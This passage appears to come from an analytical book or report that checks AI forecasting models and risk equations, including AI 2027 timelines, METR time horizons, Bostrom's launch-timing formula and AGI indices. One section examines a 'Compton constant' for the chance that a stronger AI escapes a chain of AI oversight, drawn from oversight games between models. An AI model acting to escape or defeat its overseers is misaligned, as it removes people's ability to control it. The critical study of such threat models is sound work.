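The model also included a speedup of AI research by AI. This applied to every curve, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially. The physicist ran the speedup formula backwards and found that it implied research in 2025 was about 66 percent faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic estimated in the write-up that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

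The error came from treating today's speedup of about 1.1 as the starting value of a quantity that grows exponentially. Extending the curve backwards makes the speedup fall below 1, which would mean that the AI tools of 2022 slowed researchers down. A commenter suggested a simple fix, to add human and AI progress together and let only the AI part grow.

The forecasters preferred a different method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It started with RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering, and the write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores to predict when AI would match the best human. The curve needed an assumed maximum score, and they chose 2.0, above the 1.5 they attributed to the best human. They reported that trying maximums from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But all of these are above 1.5, and a curve with a maximum of 1.4 would never reach the best human's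 score. When the physicist estimated the maximum from the data, the fit implied that AI had nearly reached it already. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably answered that such a fit makes no sense when known solutions already score higher than that maximum.

The simulation used an interval that each forecaster had typed into the code by hand, not the fitted curve. The curve's 80 percent interval for matching the best human ran from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the curve had "informed" their estimates, and he defended adjusting a fit by intuition.

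The physicist also made a mistake, at first accusing the write-up's authors of a falsehood for leaving out the hand-typed dates, which were in one of its tables. The physicist apologised and withdrew the word. The remaining complaint, that a reader would naturally assume the fitted curve fed into the results, still seems right.

A widely shared graph had a similar problem. It showed METR's data with a superexponential curve that Lifland had drawn separately from the model, though people took it for the model's prediction. He made each doubling take 15 percent less time than the last, so that the curve reached a superhuman coder at about the time one appears in the story. The version on the website also left out the two oldest AI models and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland later compared the curve with simulation runs that matched the story and agreed that the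 curve was not representative.

### Fits and backtests

The physicist's most general point is that 11 data points can establish little. A version of the superexponential curve with three fitted parameters matched METR's data closely, but so did another three-parameter curve in which growth speeds up more gently. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

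A better test is a backtest, which starts the curves at a past date and compares them with later results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, and Opus 4.6 came out 12 months later.

| Curve starting at 59 minutes | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.2 hours |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 6.2 hours |
| Starts at 4.5 months, each doubling 10% shorter | 7.6 hours |
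| METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

METR enlarged its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but the seven-month curve did worst and falls outside the interval. It was also the simplest, and the physicist had praised METR for refusing to fit anything more elaborate. The other two curves fall inside the interval, so a year of new data wasn't enough to distinguish a curve with a constant doubling time from one that reaches infinity in a finite time.

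In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated to have a horizon of 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

A backtest also has to use the curve that the model actually produces. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Another user called this strong evidence against AI 2027, because the published graph showed 4 hours by the end of the year. But Lifland had drawn the line on that graph separately from the model. With the model's central values and a start in April 2025, the equation gives 28 minutes for August and about an hour for the end of the year, so GPT-5 was close to what the model implied.

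### Is a weak model better than none?

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the physicist a $500 bounty and promised to correct the graph and clarify the write-up. They also dropped the argument that growth was superexponential because companies were releasing models sooner after training them, after the physicist showed that this would make progress look faster than it was. At first they wrote that the critique wouldn't move their median much, but Lifland later added that it plausibly could. Lifland had already been working on a revised model, which included uncertainty in *a*. Its two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030, and still gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

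They kept the model itself, which they considered "unfortunately" the best available, and challenged others to build a better one. They argued that publishing it let people see where their dates came from and criticise them. That defence has some force, since the physicist could find these errors only because the code was public. Nobody can check an expert's estimate in the same way if the expert simply says "around 2030".

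Critics answered that the best available model may still not be good enough to use. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's, and an influential paper on government debt that had a spreadsheet error. The critic argued that in both cases the numbers added weight to a mistaken claim. Another commenter thought that if you choose the function and then pick parameters that feel right, you might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland partly agreed, conceding that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

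The physicist advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and offered no rival model. But even that advice requires some rough probabilities, since no plan works in every future. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the 2027 scenario has to judge whether its probability is more like 1 percent or 30 percent. A weak model can help with that if readers treat it as a list of assumptions to vary, but it does harm when the simulation makes the forecasters' judgement look like a finding from data. AI 2027 did some of both. Its supplement showed forecasts from different people side by side, but did not prominently state how much depended on intuition.

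### The successor and its revisions

At the end of 2025 the group launched the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model still relied on METR's time horizons, but its equations also covered computing power and the effect of AI on research.

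The medians moved quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because of new data, including Opus 4.6, and partly because of the switch to version 1.1 of METR's measurements, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as the same method with a larger task suite. Both forecasters also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. If ten doublings remain, Kokotajlo's change alone shortens the timeline by 15 months.

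Kokotajlo also lowered his target, the 80 percent horizon at which coding would be automated, from three years of work to one. At four months per doubling, that moves his forecast another six months earlier. His reason was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice, by raising the measured trend and by lowering the target. Its impressiveness may well be good evidence that a shorter horizon is enough, but no measurement supports the lower target.

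By August the group was dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about how fast the trend would accelerate. They added two other ways to estimate when the milestone would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers), but their overall dates hardly changed.

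They also clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They had previously implied the opposite, although some of them had been making this assumption all along. The group's medians from before and after August may therefore be based on different assumptions.

The forecasters adjusted the model's output too. Brendan Halstead thought it was too confident, and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 percent to 60 percent. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody had found. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, moving its median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. In August he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

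### Three inputs and a date

The group considered one simple version of the uplift method the best simple model for predicting an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speedup, so the model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If *U* is the uplift today, *D* is the doubling time of the excess and *G* is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, the time remaining is

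t = D × log₂((G − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That gives May 2028. A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see how far the date moves:

| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Target | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|
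| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 |
| 1.04 | 7 months | 20 | 62 |

The target affects the forecast least. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's figure in the median case, adds less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, for which the forecasters' targets once differed by a factor of 80.

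The present uplift matters most, even though people could in principle measure it today. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because a METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, since developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4. Across the range from 1.04 to 4, the date varies between September 2027 and the spring of 2030. Even the two ends of METR's range give dates almost a year apart, because the excess over 1 is five times larger at 1.2 than at 1.04.

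The doubling time is also uncertain. It comes partly from two Anthropic surveys, which suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The newer survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because researchers he respects believed that growth was slower.

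The figure of 1.25 is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. A median and a mean can differ by a factor of three within a single set of answers, as the extinction surveys showed. Employees' tendency to exaggerate may cancel out if it is constant, as the paper argued, but the effect of changing the statistic or the people surveyed does not cancel out.

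The last two rows of the table change two inputs together. Someone who believes the employees' figure of 4 will probably believe their fast growth too, and trusting the 1.04 figure is a reason to doubt both. The plausible dates then run from spring 2027 to late 2031, and the simple model can't narrow that range without better measurements of uplift.

### Three methods, one forecaster

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue "independently" gave basically the same date for an Automated Coder. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the dates, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing parameters. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift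 parameters.

Guessing the targets before calculating the dates rules out deliberate tuning, but it isn't enough to make the methods independent. Each method depends on a target that nobody has observed. For revenue, the forecasters had to guess how much the leading AI company would be earning when it automated coding. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold higher target moves the date by about 15 months. A tenfold change in the target moves the date by about 13 months for time horizons and about 17 months for the uplift excess. Someone who already expects automated coding in 2028 will tend to imagine the revenue, horizon and uplift of a company in 2028, so the three dates can come out close together even if that person does no arithmetic when choosing the targets.

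All three methods also feed into the same larger model, with the same assumptions about computing power and about how AI speeds up research. If the correlation between the methods' errors is 0.8, then by the formula used earlier for the language models, the three together provide only as much information as about 1.2 independent methods. Nobody has measured the actual correlation. One way to reduce it would be to have different people choose the inputs for each method without seeing one another's answers.

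Less than three months later, in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a test of sorts by estimating how much faster AI was advancing at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, summarises the estimate as progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI.

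In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. If METR is right, the model's forecast was far off, and Kokotajlo had become more confident just beforehand because its three methods agreed. Lifland and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the 4 percent figure, which few forecasters would have calculated.

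### A surprised model

All of the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. Lifland had just explained why his instinct to push dates later had been right.

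The update lists several methods and their dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift relative to an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
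| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

These forecasts are again less independent than they look, since they draw largely on METR's report and on data about Anthropic. The earliest date also comes from the model that had mostly predicted a smaller speedup than the one now estimated. To get that date, the group discarded every simulated future that didn't match the estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4 runs in 100 had reached it, so the forecast depends on those few runs.

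Filtering is a legitimate way to update a model, but it can explain the surprise only with causes that are already in the equations. In most of the surviving runs, AI was already very good at research, so they predict more rapid progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. If so, the surviving runs overstate AI's contribution to it, and their date is too early. The date is fragile, since the group's predictions moved later when it also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026.

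The speedup is also uncertain. The figure of 1.7 roughly matches METR's 80 percent applied to a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4, and a speedup of 1.2 would have been much less surprising under the model. Outsiders can't check where in that range the true speedup falls, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

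The move to earlier dates also has support from outside the filtered model. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research accelerates until it produces superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. Tadepalli goes further and argues that METR's report contains no evidence about that later stage. The group nevertheless raised its forecasts for both, and now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. METR's report supports the forecast of automated AI research much better than it supports this forecast of AI surpassing top experts.

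## Risk equations and composite indices

New data can correct a timeline model within months, as METR's November report did with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Equations about losing control of AI, or about whether to build superintelligence, are rarely corrected this way because nobody has observed the quantities in them. Readers can still check these equations without new data, and similar checks work for an index that combines many scores into one.

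### Checking an equation on paper

The first check on a risk equation is whether every symbol has a unit or is a pure number, and whether it can be measured. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites two American safety standards: a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and a rate of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year for nuclear reactors. A year has 8,760 hours, so an aircraft that flew non-stop at its limit would reach about 0.088 per year. That is 876 times the reactor limit, though the aircraft standard looks ten times stricter if the units are ignored. A probability that AI escapes control likewise means little until we know whether it is per year, per AI model or per attempt.

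The next step is to vary the inputs over the range that informed people would accept. If changing a single guess within that range can move the estimated risk from negligible to nearly certain, the estimate is no better supported than that guess.

Testing a risk equation with extreme values also helps. Suppose someone defines the risk from an AI system as capability × autonomy ÷ oversight. With no oversight, the risk is infinite even for a chess program, so it can't be a probability. The result also depends on the choice of units, since measuring oversight in minutes instead of hours would divide the risk by 60.

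### The Compton constant

Before the US government tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, physicists considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do a comparable calculation before they release a superintelligent system. They would calculate the "Compton constant", named after the physicist Arthur Compton, which is the probability that such a system escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had done the calculation himself and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

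The definition comes from the paper by Engels and colleagues, which Tegmark wrote with three of his students. They imagine a chain of supervision, in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The Compton constant, *p*, is the chance that this fails once. If people repeat the process at intervals of τ, and any failure is permanent, the probability of still being in control after time *t* is

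P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

and the time until that probability falls to one half is

half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

| *p* | Chance of keeping control through 10 trials | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 99.97% | 23,100 trials |
| 1% | 90% | 69 trials |
| 10% | 35% | 6.6 trials |
| 90% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.3 trials |

The formulas pass the unit check, because *t* and τ are both times and the exponent is a pure number. The wording around them is less careful. Engels and colleagues call τ the "risk frequency" and hope that wise policy can reduce it, but τ is the time between trials, so reducing it would shorten the half-life. They also write that the "win probability" in their framework estimates *p*, but the overseers are the ones who win there, so *p* has to be 1 minus the win probability. Otherwise, escape would be certain if the overseers always won.

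A more serious problem appears when τ becomes very small. If *p* stays fixed, dividing a month of supervision into 30 daily trials makes the half-life 30 times shorter, even if the supervision hasn't changed. To avoid this, *p* has to shrink with τ. So *p* isn't a constant, and anyone who quotes a value for it needs to state what counts as one trial.

The formula also assumes that every trial carries the same independent risk, which makes it too pessimistic when *p* is uncertain, as with the six-step argument earlier. If *p* is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent, the chance of keeping control through ten trials is 55 percent. Using the average *p* of 10 percent would give 35 percent.

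### What the 90 percent rests on

Engels and colleagues tested language models in four games that stand in for oversight. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. When the stronger AI was 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in one game and 13.5, 10.0 and 9.4 percent of the time in the others. (The first figure is less impressive than it looks, since an overseer guessing at random in that game would be right half the time.)

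The paper's main text gives no Compton constant for superintelligence. Tegmark's figure of 90 percent matches the failure rate in two of the four games and probably comes from there, though the Guardian article doesn't explain its source.

If so, the choice of 400 points does most of the work. On an Elo scale, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Under the Elo formula, overseers rated 400 points below the system they oversee have a 1 in 11 chance of winning, a failure rate of 91 percent. A gap of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a gap of 800 gives 99 percent. These figures come from the formula alone, not from the results of any games. The paper's estimates differ from them because general ability doesn't translate equally into skill at each game, and because the overseers could work in several steps. But nobody knows how many points ahead of its overseers a superintelligence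 would be, and the estimated failure rate depends heavily on that guess.

Engels and colleagues are more cautious than the press coverage of their work. They call it a first small step, warn that playing an escaping AI is very different from escaping, and suggest that a usable estimate of *p* would need more realistic tests. The Guardian article mentions neither the games nor these warnings, and it changes the event from an AI escaping control to an AI posing an existential threat. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats the 90 percent figure directly below its headline.

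Tegmark's demand that companies calculate something instead of telling the public "we feel good about it" is reasonable because outsiders can check a calculation, as they did with the AI 2027 model, but it would be a mistake to treat the first attempt as an answer.

### Three in a million, or one in three million

The historical number is also unreliable. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, write that Compton and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. The Guardian gives a figure about 90 times lower, "slightly less" than one in three million, and attributes it to an interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959.

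Buck's article in *The American Weekly* is usually quoted as giving a third figure, about three in one million. The Guardian seems to have accidentally turned "three in one million" into "one in three million", and the paper's figure is ten times too high. In the usual quotation, Compton would have stopped the project if the danger had been greater than three in one million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower.

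The physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere didn't calculate a probability. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose. They found that the losses were larger, so the fire would go out. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later insisted that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities.

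They compared two energies, and other physicists could check the comparison by measuring how nitrogen nuclei react. No theory of superintelligence lets anyone calculate a similar margin, and naming *p* after Compton makes this easy to forget.

### When to launch a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses equations to argue for something close to the opposite of Tegmark's view. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die without it, and it might cure ageing. Launching it immediately, rather than never, raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of existing people if the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

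x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death now, m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so m₀ is 1/40. If everyone permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years, so m₁ is 1/1,400. With equal quality of life, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent.

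The units cancel, and the equation sensibly gives an acceptable risk of zero if superintelligence would change nothing. At the other extreme, as m₁ approaches zero, any risk short of certain death becomes acceptable. This follows from valuing every extra year equally, however many years a person already has.

The 1,400 years affect the limit less than a modest preference for benefits that come sooner does. If a successful launch had only a 10 percent chance of curing ageing and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would fall from 97 to 77 percent. If people instead valued each year 3 percent less than the one before it, the limit would fall to 44 percent.

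Bostrom also allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Write p₀ for the risk of catastrophe today and *r* for the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Without discounting, the best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. I recalculated this row of the published table:

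| Risk today | Quantity in brackets | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | none | 1% |
| 5% | 0.27 | none | 5% |
| 20% | 1.07 | 8.1 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.68 | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 80% | 4.29 | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| 95% | 5.10 | 15.5 years | 18.6% |
| 99% | 5.31 | 15.9 years | 18.6% |

All seven waiting times match the published ones. The last column, which isn't in the published table, shows that the formula sets the launch for when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent, however high it started. At that point another year of safety work would remove about 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch.

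The acceptable risk at launch depends on how fast safety progress lowers the risk each year. It is 69 percent if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, 19 percent if it falls by 10 percent, and 3 percent if it falls by half. Nobody can measure this rate because there is no way to measure the risk itself.

The tables also show more digits than such inputs can support. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on LessWrong, one cell gives a best wait of 1,130.2 years if safety improves by 0.1 percent a year. At 0.11 percent, the wait is about a century shorter. Another cell is wrong. With progress of 1 percent a year and an initial risk of 95 percent, the table gives 14.3 years, the same as the cell beside it, but the formula gives 31.4. Bostrom does advise readers at the top of the post not to fixate on the specific numbers.

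The paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means building the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The case for pausing at that point comes from a more elaborate model, which assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system is built. This is plausible, because researchers could then study the system itself, but the model can't provide evidence for it.

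### Whose lives count

The equations count only people who already exist. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves future generations to later work. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another 10,000 years at its present size, and that those lives count equally. Then a catastrophe would destroy about 10,000 further years of life for every person alive today, and the 97 percent limit becomes

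1 − (40 + 10,000) / (1,400 + 10,000) ≈ 12 percent

With a million years, it falls to about 0.14 percent. This calculation is unfavorable to superintelligence because it assumes that humanity would be safe without it and that future people would gain nothing from it. But it shows that the result depends far more on whom we count than on any of the medical assumptions.

The equation also doesn't account for how the deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would count as an improvement, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Risky surgery doesn't raise this problem, because the patient risks only their own life.

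Old and young people would also choose differently. With 3 percent discounting, someone who can expect 10 more years of life should accept a risk of up to 76 percent, compared with up to 34 percent for someone who can expect 60 more years. Bostrom discusses such conflicts and argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, including the old and sick, favours an earlier launch.

One commenter on the LessWrong post said that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would cite it as a technically correct calculation and take from it a vague sense that faster is better. A reply conceded that the person-affecting view may not be the right one overall, but defended studying one part of a complicated ethical question at a time. Another critic objected that the paper should have begun with the assumptions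 that most affect its results. A reply to this objection noted that the paper's full title includes "Existing People", and that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

I think the replies successfully defend the paper, which states its perspective in the abstract and doesn't recommend a policy. They don't help someone who sees only the 97 percent figure, which should always come with the words "for the life expectancy of people now alive".

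### The AGI score

The maker of an index faces similar choices about what to count and how heavily to weight it, and must also decide how to combine the scores. In an ordinary weighted average, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Other formulas limit or prevent this.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose an index of AI ability called the AGI score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests, and gave each a weight of 10 percent. A system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

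| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5, from 2025, does at least as well as GPT-4, from 2023, on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The totals are much more sensitive to the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and the psychological theory doesn't supply them.

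In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new should get credit towards general intelligence for being fast. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, because such a system could never score above 90 and so would never count as AGI. The objection is stronger against the intermediate scores. The 43 points missing from a score of 57 percent could take one year of research or twenty, but readers can easily interpret the score as "more than halfway there".

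*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop those that a favoured system fails. But it finds that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. The scoring also involves judgement, since Hendrycks and colleagues provide a list of tasks for people to assess by hand rather than a fixed test. Speech recognition alone is worth 4 points, so a disagreement about whether a system passes could move its total from 57 to 53.

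### Changing how the scores combine

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to letting strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *k*:

average = [(s₁ᵏ + s₂ᵏ + … + sₙᵏ) / n]^(1/k)

When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *k* falls, low scores lower the result more. When *k* is 0, it is the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. Averaging the results for *k* between −1 and 1 gives a score of 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4.

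These numbers depend on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth of the human level and gets a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5. Using 1 percent of the human level instead would give about 39 percent. No evidence favours one constant over the other, because both stand for "almost nothing".

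Fourati also points out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results of about 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. This is weak support because a share of puzzles solved and an average score across ten abilities have different units, even though both are percentages.

The same paper contains a better case for testing weights, a table of four AI models' scores on 17 benchmarks. I compared GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from late 2025:

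| Method | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary average, one benchmark counted twice | 55.2 | 55.4 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 39.7 | 42.3 |

ScreenSpot-Pro tests how well a model understands what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on it and Claude scored 36.2. Doubling the weight of this benchmark, one of 17, puts Claude ahead of GPT-5.1 overall, and so does changing the type of average. GPT-5.1's overall lead therefore depends more on how the scores are combined than on differences between the models.

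Gemini 3 Pro's first place is far more robust. It has the highest score on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, and Claude could overtake it only if the remaining one counted more than 260 times as much as each of the others. But Fourati took the scores from Google DeepMind's own report on Gemini 3 Pro. Choosing which benchmarks to include is already a form of weighting, because an omitted benchmark gets a weight of zero.

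### Minutes to midnight

IMD, a Swiss business school, publishes a risk index called the *AI Safety Clock*. It is meant to show how close the world is to "uncontrolled" AGI, meaning autonomous systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. In September 2026 the clock stood at 18 minutes to midnight.

IMD's AI Safety Clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD (2025) had moved it to 20 minutes a year later, including a single jump of four minutes, and IMD (2026) moved it to 18 in March. The reasons included the spread of AI agents and the use of AI in weapons. IMD sets the clock based on how sophisticated AI is, how independently it can act, how much it can affect the physical world, and how it is regulated.

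These are sensible things to watch, but a minute on the clock doesn't represent a length of time or a probability. Midnight would come in late 2027 at the pace of the first year and in 2030 at the pace of the following six months, but neither date means anything. No observation could show that the right reading is 25 minutes rather than 18.

The clock's scale also has a fixed endpoint. Five more jumps of four minutes would take it past midnight, so IMD will eventually have to make smaller moves for equally alarming news, or move the clock back. A reader can reasonably take the clock to mean that IMD's team is more worried than it was in 2024. Writing "more worried, mainly because of AI agents and weapons" would convey that without appearing to measure anything.

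### A scale fitted to data

The research group Epoch AI handles weights differently in its Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in 2025. Nobody decides by hand how much each benchmark counts. Epoch assumes that every AI model has a single level of ability *C*, and that every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

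score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce a large collection of actual scores. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different tests. It can likewise compare an old AI model with a new one even if they share few benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks used for each.

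The fitted scale also works for benchmarks that have become too easy. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model's expected score rises from 50 to 73 percent when its ability rises from 0 to 1, but only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent when its ability rises from 4 to 5. The second improvement would barely change an ordinary average, but the two are equal on the fitted scale.

This index has an advantage over the AGI score and the clock because its equation predicts scores. Someone can hide some of the results, fit the scale to the others, and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. If it predicts them poorly, the assumption of a single ability is wrong or too crude.

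The scale's zero point and unit are still arbitrary. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. As with temperatures in Celsius, it makes sense to compare two differences but not to call one model 10 percent more capable than another.

The choice of benchmarks still matters. If most of them test mathematics and programming, the fitted ability will mainly reflect those skills, and a model that excels at them but is poor at using a computer screen will look better than it would on a broader list. A single number can't show uneven abilities, whether it is fitted to many benchmarks or is one measurement such as perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

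The index measures ability on tests, not danger. Two models with the same score may differ in how much they would help someone make a weapon, how often they deceive their users, and how well their developers have secured them. A rising score is evidence that AI is becoming more capable, which is an important premise in many arguments about risk. Anyone who uses that premise to argue for a probability of catastrophe still has to supply and defend the others.

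## Thresholds for compute, capability and delay

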